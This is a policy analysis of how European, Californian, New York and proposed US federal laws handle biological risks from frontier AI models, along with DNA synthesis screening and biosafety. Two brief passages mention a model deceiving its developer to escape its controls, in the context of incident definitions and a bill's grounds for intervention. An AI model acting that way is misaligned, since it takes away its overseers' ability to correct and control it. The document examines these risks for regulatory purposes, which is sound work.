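Europe, California and New York have each turned some of the AI companies' promises into legal duties. Their laws mostly require a developer to write a plan for managing severe risks, follow it and report on the results. None of them sets a maximum score for models on biology tests, and only the European law lets a regulator take a model off the market.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
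| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Whom it binds | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models offered in the EU | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Largely the same companies |
| Biological risk | One of four risks that signatories of the code must assess | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk |
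| Who sees the risk assessment | The EU's AI Office | The public, in summary | The public, in summary |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

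### The European code

The AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. Most of the detail is in a code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025.

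Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

If a signatory finds that its new model is very good at troubleshooting virology experiments, it must judge which level of risk the model has reached. The company must already have defined these levels, mostly by what a model can do. It must normally bring in independent evaluators, although the code exempts companies that cannot find qualified ones. It may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, with a margin for error. It then explains all this in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

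This is close to what companies promised at Seoul, and the company still chooses where to set its thresholds. Under the law, however, an official reads the company's reasoning and can demand more documents or have the model tested. If such a test raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn. The company does not need approval before it launches the model.

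### California and New York

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the state's first attempt at a frontier AI law, in 2024. State legislators then put more weight on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). SB 53 and the RAISE Act both resulted from that change. Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315.

Under SB 53, expert-level help with a biological weapon is a catastrophic risk if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident. A large developer must publish a framework for managing such risks and follow it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that developers must also publish a report with the results of their catastrophic risk assessments before they release or modify a frontier model. The law also protects employees from retaliation if they raise safety concerns.

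The incident reports are of limited use for biology. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft, notes that the state definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The definitions also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls. A model that gives dangerous help in a virology test has neither caused harm nor deceived its developer, so the 15-day reporting deadline doesn't start. The public would learn of the result at release, in the developer's summary.

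SB 53 might apply to Anthropic's gap on contractor platforms, which the company missed in its February risk report and which continued after the law took effect. The law penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks and for making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. A violation would therefore depend on what Anthropic's framework had promised for those platforms and on whether the company should have known about the gap.

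In a February 2026 dispute over cybersecurity, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied it, and the two sides disagreed about how to read an ambiguous passage in the framework. A biological threshold defined by "meaningful" or "significant" help could easily lead to the same kind of dispute. No penalty over biological risk appears to have been made public in California or Europe so far.

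In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to deploy models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. It still differs from California's in its shorter reporting deadline, its higher penalties for repeat violations, and its creation of an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

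CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. But legislators have not agreed on how much biological risk is too much, and in practice they have left companies to decide.

Since 2023, China has required providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment before launch and register with the internet regulator. The assessment mainly covers political and other illegal content. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in 2025, mentions biological weapons, but it is guidance, not law.

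### Could an American regulator stop a release?

By early December 2026, Congress had three main bills on frontier AI before it, one of them still a discussion draft, and Anthropic had circulated a fourth text. Each would let someone stop a dangerous model, but they differ on who would have to prove what.

| Proposal | Who could stop a release | On what showing | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
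| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The Secretary of Commerce | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | In House committees; since revised |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | None; the model needs approval first | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Unacceptable danger, or in an emergency "a serious and immediate danger" | Discussion draft |
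| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if Commerce asks | Foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Leaked in October; partly under revision |

Without its safeguards, a model could give a well-resourced team significant help with a dangerous virus. Anthropic reported something close to this about Mythos 5.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. On a literal reading, a material risk that exists today would count as imminent even with no sign of an attacker, so the Secretary could act on a biology test. The developer would reply that "imminent" must mean more than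 that, and a court might agree.

One exclusion in the bill, which bears directly on biology, covers risks from information that people can find in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore defend a release by pointing to a textbook, but not to a rival's open-weight model. This would make it harder for companies to justify each release by comparison with the last, as Reflection AI did with Beam. However, another clause covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", and a company could argue that an open-weight model makes the assistance publicly available.

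The Secretary could also limit an order to particular users, purposes or means of access. For instance, Commerce might require a company to block public access to a model's biological abilities but leave them available to vetted laboratories.

The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) sets out the timetable. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order needs the written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a fresh finding. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. These limits guard against arbitrary orders, but they suit software flaws better than biological risks. Participants in the Active Site trial needed eight weeks in the laboratory, so a provisional order would expire before a similar trial could show whether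 a model was dangerous.

The bill covers only models trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations and designed for general use, so it would not apply to specialised biological models, including DNA models such as Evo 2.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act went to House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version keeps a power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. The revision also drops the July text's override of stronger state laws.

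Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. This would shift the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer. The regulator could withhold approval until the developer had dealt with the virology result, without having to show that the result made a catastrophe imminent. Like FRONTIER, the bill relies on independent organisations for testing.

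The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, so if those standards covered biology, a failed biology test could be enough to hold a model back. Hashim and colleagues call the act the strongest of the three bills but point out that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The emergency power would begin almost at once. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes that power as meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". For the first year and a half, the Secretary would therefore have only the emergency power, the tool least suited to acting on a test result.

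Anthropic's draft sets the highest bar for government intervention. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove a foreseeable and imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of not issuing an order.

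The administration used export controls against Anthropic's models in June without a published standard, which is an argument for involving a judge. But a judge would have to decide, quickly and from scratch, a question on which virologists disagree, and a test result with no known attacker would probably not show an imminent risk. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, but that would not solve either problem.

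The draft also differs from what Anthropic proposed in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes that plan as a testing regime like aviation's, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed. OpenAI's plan from the same month called for mandatory government testing before release, but the testers could not block a model, and the company could launch it if the testers missed a deadline.

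### Screening orders for DNA

Rules about models cannot control copies that people have already downloaded. Synthesis screening applies later, when someone with a design tries to buy the DNA or RNA needed to make it. In June 2026, rival AI companies asked Congress in a joint open letter to make this screening compulsory.

When an order arrives, the maker's software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. Most orders match nothing of concern. If there is a match, an expert has to judge whether it matters, because dangerous organisms share many harmless genes with their relatives. The maker also checks who the customer is, where they work and whether the order fits their research. It may ask for more evidence, refuse the order or alert the authorities.

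American makers of synthetic DNA that screen their orders mostly do so by choice. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium follow a common protocol, and the government publishes guidance. A 2024 federal framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from makers that screen, but the May 2025 executive order on dangerous research directed officials to revise or replace it. As with pathogen research, the government was relying on conditions attached to its funding, so privately funded buyers could still use makers that don't screen.

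Voluntary screening puts careful makers at a disadvantage. They pay for software and expert staff, and sometimes turn customers away, while a maker that skips the checks can charge less and deliver faster. A law would remove that advantage for domestic makers but not for foreign sellers.

The main bill to make screening compulsory is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026. It would have the Commerce Department require makers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, wrote in October that the bipartisan bill had not advanced since January. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law.

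The AI companies had little to lose by asking for a screening law, because it would regulate another industry and would not require them to change any model. They may still be right. In the forecasting study of 46 experts, screening and model safeguards together offset most of the added risk, but the study does not separate their effects. It therefore supports adding screening to model safeguards, but not replacing them with it.

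Microsoft's researchers found that redesigned toxins could get past screening software, so a law that required today's screening method would soon be out of date. It would be better for Congress to require DNA makers to pass regular tests with new sequences. Panjabi also wants screening to cover benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, and cloud laboratories, which run experiments to order.

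### Whether to fix the triggers in advance

Panjabi's case for binding rules starts with a decision in 2023. Bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi advised waiting because officials had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained transmission between people. Hospital data from the area showed no unusual rise in cases. The agreed trigger guarded against both ignoring an emergency and declaring a false one.

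Panjabi argues that AI has no such agreement. Bill Gates warned that models crossed a threshold in bio-attack capability during 2026, but "nothing followed, because no one had decided in advance" what should happen. Panjabi proposes three triggers, each paired with an action.

| Trigger | Paired action | Evidence at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators test models before deployment | Disputed: the UK institute reports novices completing difficult tasks, but the Active Site trial found no clear benefit |
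| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing in biological design tools | No public case |
| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA makers, cloud laboratories and makers of benchtop machines | Not shown for models from 2025; no published repeat with newer ones |

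These are better triggers than "a model answered a dangerous question", because each concerns the step from a computer to a laboratory. But the actions are mostly ways to detect that a trigger has been met, or precautions that should already be in place. None of them addresses what a government should do with a model once a novice has succeeded with it. The triggers are also harder to observe than the one for bird flu, because researchers still disagree about how to interpret the one large laboratory trial, while epidemiologists know how to recognise sustained transmission.

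The strongest evidence that voluntary limits give way under competition comes from the companies. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping its language about pausing, and several frameworks let a developer relax its standards if a competitor does. The White House Accord does not settle when a company must act on a biological risk. In a September letter released by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits. The coalition argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

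Khan gives the best reasons for doubt. There are no agreed methods for measuring a model's chemical or biological abilities, so a law that depends on such measurements cannot work until someone develops them. Definitions also take time. Four years after Congress required companies to report cyber incidents that affect critical infrastructure, officials had still not settled which incidents count. Khan worries most that if Congress overrode state laws before federal tests were ready, the country could lose working rules and have no replacement for years.

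This is a good argument against writing a test score into a statute, but a much weaker one against deciding in advance who judges a result, how quickly, and what restrictions can follow. The July version of FRONTIER, for example, gives officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and makes them review those requirements every year. Khan warns that the companies that know most about the subject could influence a body free to revise its own standards, and points to public consultation as a protection. A biological test might need some secrecy, but officials could still consult the public on what it should measure and what would happen if a model failed.

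Opponents also say that rules protect large companies. Khan compares audits and compulsory evaluations to a tollbooth for start-ups trying to reach the frontier. FRONTIER's July text scales duties to size to address this. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed evaluator, which would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. But biological risk does not depend on revenue. A small company that released a very capable open-weight model could add more risk than a large one that kept its model behind filters, and it would have no licensed evaluator to report the danger. A duty to get an outside biological test before releasing weights would fit the risk better than a revenue limit.

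Researchers complain instead that controls on tools and data would slow science. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) covers a RAND report that proposes nine measures, including managing access to sensitive information, detecting misuse and disrupting access to materials. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", and suggested pairing limits on the most hazardous data with large public projects to produce data for curing disease. On this view, there is still time to write careful rules, but screening should come first because it burdens scientists only when an order raises a question, while limits on data affect everyone who uses it.

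### Accidents

Nearly all these laws and proposals are about people who mean harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, which Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman published in August 2026, argues that policy has neglected accidents. AI lets more people attempt more ambitious biology, and some of them will lack the training and equipment to do it safely. Sudarshan and Hersman are especially concerned with "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, who work at the edges of the usual rules without clearly meaning harm.

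Weapons programmes have accidents too. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. A state that used AI to expand such a programme could cause an outbreak without intending to.

Sudarshan and Hersman prioritize four measures. Users would need proof of good biosafety practice before getting access to a model's high-risk biological abilities. A central registry would record accidents and near misses involving AI. Funders, insurers and investors would check biosafety standards before backing a project. Automated laboratories would get containment standards and agreed conditions for stopping an experiment.

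The first measure would fill a gap in trusted access. Companies mainly check who a scientist is and what the work is for, so an honest applicant with a badly run laboratory could pass. Small institutes and laboratories in poorer countries would struggle most with the cost, so someone would have to pay for training and inspection as well as certificates.

Accidents are more common than attacks but usually do less damage, and GovAI presents biosafety as a foundation for measures against misuse, not a substitute for them. Even so, some of the agenda could start before the dispute about thresholds is resolved. A registry would require a clear description of what went wrong, but no agreement on how dangerous a model is. It would also record events that the state laws miss, such as when a technician notices an AI agent's faulty plan before anyone is hurt.
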